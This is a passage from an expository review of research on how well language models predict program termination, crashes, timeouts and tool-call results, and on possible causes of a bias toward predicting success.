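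### Whether the mistakes favour "terminates"

GPT-4o's lower F1 on non-terminating programs, the rarer class, is not enough to show that it predicts termination too often. A model that ignored the code and answered "terminates" at random 65.6% of the time would score about 0.66 on terminating programs and 0.34 on the others. GPT-4o also answered "unknown" 26% of the time, which lowers its F1 even though those answers don't predict termination.

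Sultan and colleagues don't count missed non-terminating programs and false alarms separately, but we can estimate both rates for the two best models from the paper's figures on proofs. GPT-5 gave valid proofs for 41.4% of the non-terminating programs it recognised, or 40.7% of all non-terminating programs, so it must have recognised 98.3% of them all (40.7/41.4). A similar calculation gives the rate of false alarms.

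| Model | Endless loops missed (including "unknown") | False alarms on terminating programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 1.7% | about 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 2.0% | about 2.9% |

Neither model was biased towards predicting "terminates". For the other three models, this calculation doesn't reproduce the published F1 scores, so it can't be used to separate their errors. GPT-5's mistakes were concentrated in a few groups of programs. It failed on 15% of one large group of multi-threaded programs, mostly by predicting infinite loops that didn't exist.

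The prompt may have contributed to this balance, because it described wrongly predicting termination as the most severe error and included an example of a program that never stops.

Bayer and colleagues gave no such warning, and most of their models did favour "terminates". In one run of all 14 models on 50 terminating and 50 non-terminating programs, the models wrongly predicted termination 136 times (about 19% of predictions on non-terminating programs) and wrongly predicted an endless loop 31 times (about 4% of predictions on terminating programs). Twelve models were more accurate on the terminating programs. The exceptions were OpenAI's two open models, GPT-OSS 120B and 20B. GPT-OSS 120B identified every endless loop but recognised only 76.5% of the programs that stop.

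Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Bayer and colleagues' test, it missed 15% of endless loops and raised false alarms on 2% of terminating programs, for a criterion of about 0.5, where zero would be best. In Sultan and colleagues' test, its criterion was slightly below zero. Sultan and colleagues turned on its reasoning mode, warned it about the more serious error and let it answer "unknown", while Bayer and colleagues did none of these. The programs also differed, so we can't tell which change mattered, but the comparison suggests that the bias is not a fixed property of the model.

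Some of the false predictions of termination came from misunderstanding the question. Bayer and colleagues had a language model classify the 136 cases, and it attributed 66 to confusing "can terminate" with "must terminate". A model making this mistake finds one input on which the program stops and answers as if it had checked every input. That looks like happy-path bias, but the same model might do well if asked about one specific input.

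### Correct verdicts without valid proofs

Sultan and colleagues asked models to prove that a program can run forever by producing a graph of its states with a cycle that can repeat endlessly. A verification tool checked each graph. GPT-5 gave a valid proof for only 41.4% of the endless loops it recognised, and GPT-4o for 27.3%.

One program starts with an arbitrary whole number and keeps looping while the number is negative. Each pass adds 1 unless the number is −5, which stays unchanged. Any starting value of −5 or below therefore gets stuck at −5. CWM gave this condition correctly, but the cycle in its graph went through the step that adds 1. That cycle can't repeat forever, because the number would eventually reach 0.

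An invalid graph doesn't always mean that the model guessed. On 40 short programs, three models got 82% to 87% correct on the first attempt when they could state the condition as a formula, compared with 75% to 80% for graphs. The main test was also stricter than the competition, which accepts a proof if any one of several checkers validates it. Still, a user who receives only a verdict has no independent way to check it, and the test required no proof for a verdict of "terminates".

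Accuracy also fell as programs got longer. The programs that GPT-5 wrongly judged to terminate averaged about 13,500 tokens, three times the average for those it correctly judged to terminate. The programs it wrongly judged to run forever averaged 6,600 tokens. For this model, length seems to have contributed more to missed infinite loops than to false alarms, though there were few misses.

### Reasoning before answering

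*CWM* (2025) describes Meta's Code World Model, a language model trained partly on records of running programs. The paper also introduced a smaller test called HaltEval-prelim, with 115 Python programs that terminate and 115 that don't. A model must either answer that the program terminates or give an input on which it runs forever. The researchers ran the program on that input and accepted the claim if it was still running after five seconds.

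Without reasoning, CWM scored 0.37 and Qwen3-32B 0.49, both below the 0.5 that a model would get by always answering "terminates". With reasoning, both reached about 0.94. The low scores don't necessarily mean that the models predicted termination, since a model that correctly predicted an endless loop but gave the wrong input also got no credit.

The CWM report warns that real software has hundreds or thousands of terminating loops for every endless one. A model that was right 94% of the time on both kinds would raise about 60 false alarms per 1,000 terminating loops and might catch only one endless loop.

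The five-second cut-off, which Spiess and colleagues also used, only approximates non-termination. In the CWM report's example, a program runs for 7.5 million years and then stops. The report's scoring counts "does not terminate" as wrong for this program, even though it would exceed any practical time limit.

### Finishing within a time limit

This function counts the matching pairs in a list by comparing every item with every item:

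```python
def count_matches(items):
    matches = 0
    for a in items:
        for b in items:
            if a == b:
                matches += 1
    return matches
```

Suppose each comparison takes a millionth of a second. A list of 1,000 items needs a million comparisons and takes 1 second. A list of 10,000 items needs 100 million and takes about 100 seconds, so it times out under a 30-second limit. The longest list that finishes within the limit has about 5,500 items.

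A model could correctly predict that the loop always ends, and even the exact number it returns, but still get the timeout wrong. Whether the loop times out also depends on how fast the work grows, how long the list is, how fast the machine runs and what the time limit is. On a machine four times as fast, the list of 10,000 would finish in 25 seconds.

Models often mispredict how a program's running time grows with the size of its input. The CWM report includes results from BigO(Bench), a benchmark that tests this skill. A model gets credit for a problem only if it is right about every growth rate that the problem's solutions can have. CWM got credit for 41.3% of problems, and the three models it was compared with got credit for 36.6% to 39.0%.

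Models are generally better at comparing running times than at estimating them, but an agent needs an estimate to predict whether a script will finish within 30 seconds. *PerfReasoning* (2026) found that models compared the performance of hardware designs well, but the programs they wrote to calculate performance could give wrong absolute values. In *Detecting Soft Errors in Parallel Software with LLM-tuned Instruction Duplication* (2026), a model predicted that spreading one program over eight threads would cut its running time to 15% of the original, when it saved no time. However, the model correctly predicted how performance would change between 8 and 16 threads. *Counting Without Running* (2025), reviewing earlier work, concluded that general-purpose models have not yet learned precise rules for how much computation each operation requires.

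A model that reads the code perfectly may still be unsure whether a program will time out, because the same program takes different times on different runs. *s2n-bignum-bench* (2026) attributes this variation to the operating system's scheduling, memory use and other work running in parallel, and reports timing every proof in the benchmark three times before setting limits. The limits are also partly a matter of choice. *PROBE* (2026), a code-generation benchmark, allows three times as long as the slowest reference solution took on its longest test.

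Direct evidence on whether models predict too few timeouts is hard to find. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) had models judge 900 competition programs, with "Time Limit Exceeded" as one of the possible verdicts. But the accuracy they report measures only whether a model correctly predicted whether a program would be accepted. If a model predicted that a program would give a wrong answer and the program timed out, the prediction counted as correct.

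More is known about how models estimate their own working time, which they mostly overestimate. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed the agents on the same tasks in separate runs. The forecasts were too high in 83% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 66% for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for Claude Fable 5.1. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that the median estimates of GPT-5 and GPT-4o were four to six times too high. A small model, OLMo3-7B, overestimated the time for easy tasks but predicted only 39% of the actual time for the hardest ones, which are most likely to reach a time limit.

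These results concern an agent's work on a whole task, including the time it spends generating text, so they may not carry over to the running time of a program. If they did, the larger models would predict too many timeouts. The size of the errors is a problem whether the forecasts are too high or too low. Fable 5.1 had the smallest typical error of the three agents, a factor of 2.6, so even its forecast of 20 seconds would be little help in predicting whether a run will finish within a 30-second limit.

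Engineers sometimes choose pessimistic estimates. *PrETi* (2025) describes traditional timing-analysis tools designed never to underestimate a program's running time, which as a result often overestimate it early in development. This is sensible when missing a deadline is much worse than reserving too much time.

### What a timeout leaves unknown

Suppose `count_matches` also writes a line to a file after each item in the outer loop. If the system stops it after 30 of its 100 seconds, it will have processed about 3,000 of the 10,000 items, and the file may contain about 3,000 lines. A version that writes the file only at the end would leave nothing. The caller could receive the same timeout message in both cases. If the timeout ended only the caller's wait and the program is still running, the file may keep changing after the caller looks at it.

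How much the caller learns after a timeout depends on the software that connects the model to its tools. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) built a system that returns any available partial output when a command times out. In the tests for *MathlibPR* (2026), the software immediately marked a timed-out agent run as invalid and did not recover its partial output. Partial output helps, but it shows only what the program printed, which may differ from what it changed.

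A run can time out after the agent has already completed the required action. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, describes a run in which Grok 4.6 had to look up the status of an order. It tried 18 times to verify the customer with a PIN that didn't work. During those attempts it made the correct lookup and learned that the order had been delivered, but it never told the customer and kept asking for the PIN. The run ended after 600 seconds and was recorded as a timeout. Repeating a lookup is harmless, but if the action had been a refund, an agent that assumed the timeout meant nothing had happened might have issued it twice.

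## Why a model may expect success by default

The models that Spiess and colleagues tested missed far fewer exceptions when the prompt mentioned exceptions, so any explanation of the bias toward success must account for models that can foresee a failure and still predict success. The possible causes are the text that models learn from, the names and comments that describe what code is for, the signals inside a model that mark an error, and the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Several could contribute, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

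### What training text contains

People mostly publish code they expect to work, and they seldom publish a record of its runs. In such text, a line that opens a file is usually followed by a line that reads it, and rarely by a `FileNotFoundError`. A model trained to continue this text could learn that steps normally succeed. This explanation is plausible but conjecture. Researchers could test it directly by varying the share of failures in the training text and measuring how the model's predictions change.

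This expectation becomes a bias when a model applies it to code that fails more often than the code it learned from. Failure rates differ widely between collections. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) gathered 48,646 Python submissions from 579 learners in *PyMETA*. An error stopped 28.9% of them, and another 23.4% ran but gave wrong results. The table compares this collection with two from earlier sections and gives the most accurate criterion for each, assuming a sensitivity (d′) of 2.

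| Programs | Stopped by an error or timeout | Best criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Contest submissions (Bieber and colleagues) | 6.6% | 1.32 |
| Learners' submissions (Tang and colleagues) | 28.9% | 0.45 |
| Agents' machine-learning scripts (Ko and colleagues) | 69% | −0.40 |

A model that kept the contest criterion when judging the agents' scripts would catch 37% of the failures, compared with 92% under the best criterion. The models Ko and colleagues tested did not behave this way, but the prompt named failure as a possible outcome.

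The rates are only roughly comparable. Bieber and colleagues ran each program on one input, while the learners' programs were run on several tests, any of which could expose an exception. In addition, about half of the learners' errors were syntax or indentation problems. None of the three collections is a sample of a language model's training text, so the table shows how a mismatch could cause bias without showing that it does.

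*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) attributes models' higher error rate on edge cases partly to the rarity of such cases in training data, but the researchers did not examine any training data. They asked four reasoning models to predict the results of 427 Python programs, each with five regular inputs, five edge cases (such as empty strings or the largest allowed value) and two invalid inputs that raise an error. The models were wrong on 2.3% to 8.2% of regular inputs and 8.9% to 13.0% of edge cases.

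The models failed to recognise only 5.3% to 11.7% of invalid inputs, and three of the four did better on them than on edge cases. This suggests that rarity alone doesn't determine difficulty, since it should make invalid inputs at least as hard as edge cases. The comparison isn't quite fair, because noticing that an input is invalid doesn't require calculating an exact value, and many of the invalid inputs were obvious, such as a string where the program needs a number.

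### Reading the intention instead of the code

Suppose a function called `average_price` adds up a list of prices and divides by the list's length. On an empty list it raises a `ZeroDivisionError`, but its name suggests that it returns a number. A model that relies on the name may predict a number without checking whether the length is zero.

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how far such text can mislead a model. The researchers took 1,279 output-prediction questions, 800 about short synthetic functions and 479 about people's solutions to programming problems, and added false text to the code. Some versions had comments that contradicted the code, some printed false messages as they ran, and some had a plausible but wrong hint about the result. The researchers ran every altered program to confirm that it still worked. The table shows the average fall in accuracy across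 17 models, relative to their accuracy on the unaltered code.

| Added text | Model answers directly | Model reasons step by step |
|---|---|---|
| False comments | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| False printed messages | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| Plausible wrong hint | 19.7% | 6.2% |

In the final version of their paper, Lam and colleagues report that changes to the text and structure of code lowered models' performance by an average of 23.2%, or 13.8% when the models reasoned step by step. Reasoning helped least against printed messages, because models often included the messages in their explanation of what the program does.

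Telling a model to ignore comments made little difference when it answered directly. DeepSeek-V3 was right on 67.8% of the human-written programs. Its score fell to 39.7% when the researchers added false comments, and was 41.8% when they also told it to ignore the comments. When it reasoned step by step, the instruction raised its score from 70.2% to 82.1%, still below the 92.1% it reached without false comments.

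Among models trained to reason at length, the effect varied widely. On the same programs, the wrong hints cut the accuracy of o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, from 100% to 71.6%, while DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one percentage point. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of the size of the effect in current models.

The added text may have lowered accuracy by distracting the models rather than misleading them. Two other experiments suggest that models follow misleading cues. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) describes giving one program the variable and function names of another. The models' answers shifted toward what the borrowed names suggested, while meaningless names had a smaller effect or none. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter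 Qwen2.5 model, reasoning step by step, correctly predicted an average of 83% of the variables in a program. Its score fell to 75% when unfamiliar signs replaced the usual symbols, and to 36% when familiar symbols swapped meanings. Unfamiliarity accounts for little of the larger drop, so the model was probably using the symbols' old meanings, as in the experiment by Marinov and colleagues.

Every program in *CodeCrash* ran successfully, so a model misled by a false comment predicted the wrong value rather than missing a crash. The link to happy-path bias is therefore an inference. Comments and names normally describe what happens when code works, so a model that relies on them will tend to predict success. A comment warning of a crash might just as easily lead a model to predict an error that doesn't occur.

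*When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) argues that a model given a fragment of code fills in the missing context with assumptions about what the developer intended but didn't write down. For example, code that copies memory may be correct only if the two regions don't overlap. A model that assumes the developer ensured this will judge the code safe. Agents similarly lack context when they can't see the state of the machine.

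### Crashes mistaken for wrong answers

Tang and colleagues measured something closer to missed crashes. They gave models a problem, a reference solution and a learner's program, and asked them to name the first error or say that there was none. One possible answer was "logic error", meaning that the program runs but gives the wrong result. A model that gives this answer for a program that crashes has recognised a fault but wrongly predicted that the program would run.

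DeepSeek-V3, one of the older models in the test, often predicted that a program would run when an error in fact stopped it. The table shows how often, counting both "logic error" and "no error" as predictions that the program would run.

| Actual error | Predicted to run |
|---|---|
| Infinite or excessive recursion | 98% |
| Input ended too early | 88% |
| Missing dictionary key | 87% |
| Position outside a list | 79% |
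| Wrong type of data | 50% |
| Undefined name | 18% |
| Invalid syntax | 13% |

The models' explanations suggest that they were judging the learner's idea, which Tang and colleagues call intent-first reasoning. In one case, a program to identify leap years contained a full-width colon, which Python can't parse, but the model objected to the order of the leap-year conditions, which the computer never reached. However, a model's explanation isn't a reliable record of how it reached its answer, and the prompt included the reference solution, which encouraged the models to compare the learner's program with it.

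A model that judges code by its appearance can also predict errors that don't occur. One model predicted a syntax error because `return'100'` has no space after `return`, although Python accepts it.

The problem has shrunk in newer models. Tang and colleagues calculated how often each model answered "logic error" when another answer was correct, giving each of the 13 other answers equal weight. The rate ranged from 17.6% to 92.8% for four earlier models, and from 4.2% to 9.9% for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some of the remaining mistakes were reasonable. For example, all four newer models answered "logic error" for a program that prints `param[5]` and crashes only on words of five letters or fewer. The five-letter word that caused the crash was in a hidden test.

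Studies that classify mistakes in models' reasoning suggest that many wrong predictions have more ordinary causes than an expectation of success. Abdollahi and colleagues sorted 1,400 mistakes on regular inputs and edge cases into nine classes. Of these, 670 (48%) were computation errors, such as faulty arithmetic or a miscounted list. In another 99 (7%), the model reasoned plausibly but skipped a necessary check. This class is the closest to assuming that code does what it should. In *RepoReasoner* (2026), which uses code from whole software projects, between 50.0% and 82.9% of mistakes, depending on the model, were well-formatted answers based on flawed reasoning.

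These classifications can't show how common happy-path bias is. Abdollahi and colleagues left the invalid inputs out of their nine classes, so the classes don't include the errors that models failed to predict. They did find runtime errors that models had invented. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted a timeout for a program that was only slow. The class that covers both invented errors and invented numbers had only 34 cases.

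### Signals for errors inside a model

While a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A feature is a direction in the space of these lists that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations **x** from a small selection of directions:

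**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d₁** + f₂**d₂** + … + fₙ**dₙ**

Here **b** is a constant, **dᵢ** is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly the feature is active. The smallest version had about a million features, but fewer than 300 were active on a typical token.

One feature responded to a misspelled variable name in Python and to similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not to misspellings in English prose. It also responded to division by zero and invalid arguments. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad range of coding errors, though probably not all of them.

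To test whether the feature affects the model's predictions, they clamped it. Clamping means replacing fᵢ with a chosen value c, which adds (c − fᵢ)**dᵢ** to the activations, and then letting the model continue. When they clamped the feature to a high value on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. With a slightly different prompt, it rewrote the code without the bug, although this result depended on the details of the prompt.

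The second result looks exactly like a false success, so changing one internal signal can be enough to produce one. It does not show that ordinary false successes arise this way. The clamp set the feature to a negative value, which is outside its normal range because the autoencoder never assigns negative values. The experiment also consists of only a few examples, with no count of how often the clamp worked. It does not show whether the feature is weak when the model misses a bug without intervention, or whether it is active and something later in the computation overrides it.

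The feature also gives a little evidence about training text. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts tend to get a feature only in larger sets of features. For cities, chemical elements and similar groups, a set of a million features usually included concepts that occur more than about once per million tokens. The coding error feature appeared in that set, the smallest one, which suggests that errors are not especially rare in training text if the same rule holds for them. Some of the text that activated the feature most strongly also included crashes and error handling.

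In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) searched a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2b, for features that predict whether its code will be correct. They measured the features at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The best feature for incorrect code had an F1 score of 0.821, and the best for correct code had 0.504. The paper concludes that the model represents errors as detectable anomalies but has no matching representation of correctness.

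The scores are weak evidence for this conclusion because most of the model's solutions were wrong. The reported precision and recall imply that about 64% to 71% were incorrect, assuming the feature for correct code did no worse than chance. Flagging every solution as incorrect would then give an F1 between 0.78 and 0.83. Both features had an AUROC of about 0.6, little better than guessing.

Changing the activations to strengthen a feature associated with correct code fixed 4.04% of the wrong solutions but broke 14.66% of the right ones. These experiments concern how the model writes code, and a model might use different signals to predict what someone else's code will do.

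### Later training and general optimism

After learning from text, most models go through post-training, in which developers train them to follow instructions and give answers that people or automated graders prefer. This could encourage models to say that a plan will work. *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026) conjectures that a preference for affirmative language leads models to accept wrong ideas about how code behaves. Reasoning errors, mostly cases where a model settled on an unsatisfactory hypothesis, made up 43.3% of the failures of the three strongest models it tested.

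Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure optimism directly. They wrote 60 scenarios about exams, businesses, health and similar matters, and asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. They then calculated a score called Skew:

Skew = P(success) − [100 − P(failure)]

Both probabilities are percentages, and in the paper, a positive Skew counts as optimism. Fourteen models had positive scores, from +4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative scores.

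The formula for Skew can be rearranged as P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so Skew measures how far the two answers are from adding up to 100, not optimism in the ordinary sense. A model that gives a coin toss a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure is very optimistic, but its Skew is 0. If it answered 60% to both questions, its Skew would be +20, even though those answers favour neither outcome.

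GPT-5.4-mini's estimates averaged about 57% for success and 56% for failure, giving a Skew of +13.1, which Cho and Koshiyama describe as inflation of both estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged about 43% for success and 49% for failure. Averaging each model's success estimate with the chance of success implied by its failure estimate gives about 50% for GPT-5.4-mini and 47% for Sonnet, a much smaller gap than their Skews suggest. The scenarios have no known true probabilities, so there is no way to tell which model is more accurate.

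The benchmark provides evidence that post-training changes how models state probabilities. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after post-training. Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9. They suggest that developers' different reward methods explain the split, but they did not test this. Skew can't show whether post-training made the models expect success more often.

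These judgements may not carry over to program runs. When a scenario stated the probability, every model repeated it and Skew was zero, so the effect appears only when the model has to guess. A command that depends on an unseen server is closer to that situation than a short program with a known input, which largely determines its own outcome. The wording of the question also affected the scores in a pilot with seven models. Six scored negative when asked how strongly they would recommend an action, but all seven scored positive when asked about the importance of opportunities and risks.

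Results on code don't follow the same ranking either. Claude Opus 4.7 leaned toward "no violation" in the test by Bayer and colleagues, although its predecessor, Opus 4.6, was one of the two models with a negative Skew. This is only weak evidence, because the versions and tasks differ.

### Observations that would separate the causes

The most useful experiment would give a model the same failing and successful programs before and after post-training, using meaningful names in one version and meaningless names in another. Researchers would ask both "Will this succeed?" and "Will this fail?" to offset any tendency to overestimate the likelihood of whichever outcome the question mentions. They would count both wrongly predicted successes and wrongly predicted errors.

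If training text is the main cause, the bias should be present before post-training and remain when names and comments are removed. Two otherwise identical models trained on text with different shares of failed runs should also differ in how readily they predict failure. If the cause is stated intent, replacing informative names with meaningless ones should make a model less likely to predict success for a run that fails, with the program and input otherwise unchanged. A false warning of a crash should make it more likely to predict an error for a run that succeeds. If post-training is responsible, the bias should appear or grow only after post-training, with the names and the program unchanged.

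Any of these causes could act through the model's internal signals. Researchers could record error features while a model makes ordinary mistakes, without clamping any of them. If the features are inactive when the model misses a crash, it has probably not detected the fault. If they are as active as when it predicts a crash correctly, the model has detected the fault, and the false prediction of success comes from how it turns that signal into an answer.

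## Predicting failed actions in terminals and tool environments

The code and the input determined the outcome of most programs in the earlier sections. The outcome of a terminal command also depends on the state of the machine. `python train.py` can work on one computer and fail on another, or work in the morning and fail in the afternoon, with no change to the script. A model that can't see the machine's state has to guess the outcome, and it may guess the usual result for that kind of command.

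### What the command doesn't show

Suppose `train.py` reads a data file, downloads a pretrained model, trains it further and saves the result. The script has many preconditions, and almost none of them appear in the command that runs it.

| What the script needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The data file | A `FileNotFoundError` |
| Permission to write to the output folder | A `PermissionError` |
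| The right packages, in compatible versions | An `ImportError`, or a `TypeError` if a function's arguments have changed |
| Enough memory and disk space | The operating system kills the process, or the save stops partway |
| A network connection | A connection error or a timeout |
| An earlier command that moved to the right folder | A `FileNotFoundError`, although the file exists elsewhere |

The base rate of failure also depends on the environment. Zhang and colleagues tested agents in two text-based simulators and measured how often each rejected an agent's action as invalid. ALFWorld, a simulated household, rejected 16% to 31% of actions, depending on the model and method. ScienceWorld, a simulated school laboratory, rejected 57% to 73%. An agent that always expected its action to be accepted would usually be wrong in ScienceWorld but not in ALFWorld.

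### What a language world model receives and returns

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes two language world models that simulate terminals and six other environments. At each turn, the model predicts the next observation, ô, from a description of the environment, c, and the observations, o, and actions, a, so far:

ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

For a terminal, the description gives the task, the permitted keystrokes and some sample exchanges, and may list the starting state. One prompt specifies Ubuntu 22.04, Python 3.10.12, 16 GB of memory, 41 GB of free disk space and the working folder `/workspace`. The agent's action consists of keystrokes and a waiting time. In one sample exchange, the agent enters a `git clone` command, and the screen shows only that copying has begun. The agent then types nothing and waits three seconds, and the screen shows the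 finished download.

The model predicts the text that would appear on the screen, including any error message. It doesn't separately indicate whether the command succeeded, so a command that fails without printing anything would look like one that worked.

The same prompt can include instructions about how the simulation should go. In one example, the agent installs the PyTorch library on a machine with only 2 GB of free disk space. The download finishes, but unpacking fails because the disk is full, and the downloaded file stays in the cache. A model that didn't know about the disk space would reasonably predict a successful installation. But the instructions also state that the installation fails, and simulating a failure the model has been told about is much easier than predicting one.

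To compare world models, the Qwen team collected 2,170 turns from real agent runs. A language model compared each predicted output with the real one and graded it on five qualities, such as factual accuracy and format, for a score out of 100. On terminal turns, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.2, the larger of the two Qwen world models scored 57.7, and GPT-5.4 scored 53.7. In a separate experiment, the team trained a smaller model on terminal data alone using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs, and its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0. These scores all combine failed and successful commands, so they can't show whether a model predicts success too often.

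### Success predicted by analogy

Zhang and colleagues give two examples of a false success. Their world model keeps a memory of past actions and their results. Before each forecast, it retrieves the five past actions whose wording is most similar to the new one. The measure of similarity is the number of words two actions share, divided by the number of different words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

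In the household, the agent had to put two soap bottles in a cart, and it tried "take soapbottle 2 from garbagecan 1". The closest match in memory was "take soapbottle 1 from shelf 1", which had worked. The two commands contain seven distinct words between them and share four, for a similarity of 0.57. The memory also showed that the second bottle was in the garbage can. The model predicted that the agent would pick it up, but the simulator returned "Nothing happens."

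The paper doesn't explain why the action failed. The agent may still have been holding the first bottle, since ALFWorld lets it carry only one object at a time. Whatever the reason, two commands can share most of their words but differ in the condition that determines whether they succeed.

In the laboratory, the agent tried to connect a light bulb to a switch "using yellow wire". The model predicted a successful connection, but the simulator didn't recognise the command. This time, a lack of failed examples doesn't explain the mistake, because three of the five retrieved actions had failed, all because they didn't name the exact contact points on the components. The new command did name them, as the two successful examples had, so success was a reasonable prediction. The simulator apparently rejected the command because of its phrasing, which wasn't the cause of any of the retrieved errors.

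These case studies were chosen to show how retrieval can mislead, so they can't measure how common such mistakes are. The paper's overall scores can't either, because they combine successful and failed actions. With its full memory, the Gemma-4-26B model predicted the exact observation 52.9% of the time in the household and 51.6% in the laboratory. The closest aggregate figures are the error rates that Saban and colleagues measured, but those rates alone don't establish a bias toward success.

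### Failed calls with the full state in view

If false successes come from missing information, they should become rare when a model can see everything relevant. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, created conditions close to this. They used 400 calls to tools in 167 simulated systems, such as a fund manager's records or a login service. For each call, they gave seven models the complete stored data, the call and the tool's code. The models had to predict the tool's reply and list every change to the data. Liu and colleagues compared the answers with what happened when the tool ran, using two metrics:

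- Feedback Match requires the predicted reply to be identical to the real one.
- Config Match applies the predicted changes to the old data and requires the result to be identical to the real new data.

The table shows the range across the seven models, which answered without reasoning first.

| Type of call | Calls | Feedback Match | Config Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails, changes nothing | 20 | 15–95% | 100% |
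| Succeeds, changes nothing | 80 | 65–84% | 99–100% |
| Succeeds, makes 1–2 changes | 50 | 10–96% | 22–50% |
| Succeeds, makes 3–6 changes | 200 | 13–82% | 9–18% |
| Succeeds, makes 7–12 changes | 50 | 8–74% | 4–28% |

All seven models left the data unchanged in all 20 failed calls. The 15% Feedback Match score is Claude Sonnet 4.6's, and most of its mistakes were in formatting. When a tool returned a record containing both `'success': False` and the error `'Security not found'`, Claude returned only the words "Security not found". The other six models reproduced between 16 and 19 of the 20 error replies exactly, so each must have predicted at least 80% of the failures. Some of their remaining answers may also have differed only in wording.

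The perfect Config Match score is weaker evidence than it looks. With only 20 cases, a model that wrongly listed a change to the data in 10% of failed calls would still have a 12% chance of getting them all right. The metric also can't distinguish a model that predicts a failure from one that lists no changes for some other reason. In one of the 20 calls, Claude predicted the reply "Workout scheduled successfully" when the tool had returned an error, but its answer still passed Config Match because it listed no changes to the data.

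Models also listed no changes for some calls that should have made many. Answering "no changes" would be right for every call in the first two rows of the table, which make up 25% of the benchmark. The seven models scored between 32.5% and 42.3% overall.

The models' main difficulty was working out the full effect of a successful call. One call checks a one-time password and updates five fields, including the time of the check. Six of the seven models predicted the tool's reply correctly, but none predicted all five updates. Qwen3.5 came closest, identifying every field but getting the time wrong by 34 seconds. No model could have worked out the exact time from the code. Such values appear in 23% to 28% of the cases where models failed to predict three or more changes, so they account for only a minority of the errors.

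These mistakes aren't false successes, because the calls did succeed, but they can cause false successes later. An agent that doesn't know the password has been marked as used may expect it to work a second time. In a larger test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 predicted the new data correctly for 65% of calls that made a single change. If its errors were independent, it would have the right data after five such calls only about 12% of the time. Errors don't build up this way in the benchmark, because every call starts from the correct data.

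### Rejections that never happened

Models in the same benchmark also sometimes predicted errors for calls that succeeded. One call added three wildlife observations, and the tool accepted all of them. In the six sets of predictions that the paper describes, four models predicted that the tool would reject the observations. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that the tool would treat them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 predicted that the tool would report valid latitudes, such as 38.75, as invalid.

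In another case, a call successfully marked a task as completed, but three models predicted an error. DeepSeek predicted an "already completed" error, although the prompt listed the task as "in progress". Gemini predicted that the task depended on another unfinished one, and MiniMax-M2.7 predicted that the task didn't exist.

Real software often rejects duplicate records, impossible coordinates and attempts to complete a task twice. The models seem to have applied these familiar rules instead of following the code they were given. Assuming that a pickup works because pickups usually do is a similar mistake, so relying on familiar patterns can lead models to predict failures that don't happen as well as miss ones that do. Liu and colleagues don't count the invented rejections, and it isn't clear which error is more common.

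### Crashes in machine-learning scripts

The work by Ko and colleagues falls between these two conditions because their prompt describes the packages, the data and the time limit but not the whole machine. They tested prompted models, which often predicted failure for clean runs, and their own world model, MLE-World, which they built by training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the results of 497,056 scripts. Given a script and a description of its environment, MLE-World predicts the type of exception (or none), the script's printed output, the validation score (how well the model trained by the script does on data held back from training) and whether the script will write its results file.

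The table shows how often each method was right on 1,700 new scripts. Two simple baselines use the training records without any model. One predicts the most common result for the task, and the other copies the result of the most similar training script. The researchers counted a predicted validation score as right if it was within 5% of the real one.

| Method | Exception type, or none | Printed output | Validation score |
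|---|---|---|---|
| Most common result for the task | 34.2% | – | 55.2% |
| Result of the most similar script | 41.1% | 28.0% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, prompted | 27.5% | 17.8% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prompted | 57.2% | 41.1% | 18.6% |
| MLE-World | 86.4% | 77.9% | 78.1% |

Copying the result of a similar script predicts validation scores fairly well, because scores within a task tend to be close together. It predicts crashes badly, because changing one line can change the error or remove it.

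MLE-World predicted the right exception type for 83.7% of crashes and correctly predicted 95.6% of clean runs. It was least accurate on timeouts, at 61.7%, although the two prompted models did far worse, at 21.0% and 24.7%. The prompt doesn't describe the hardware, which makes running times hard to estimate.

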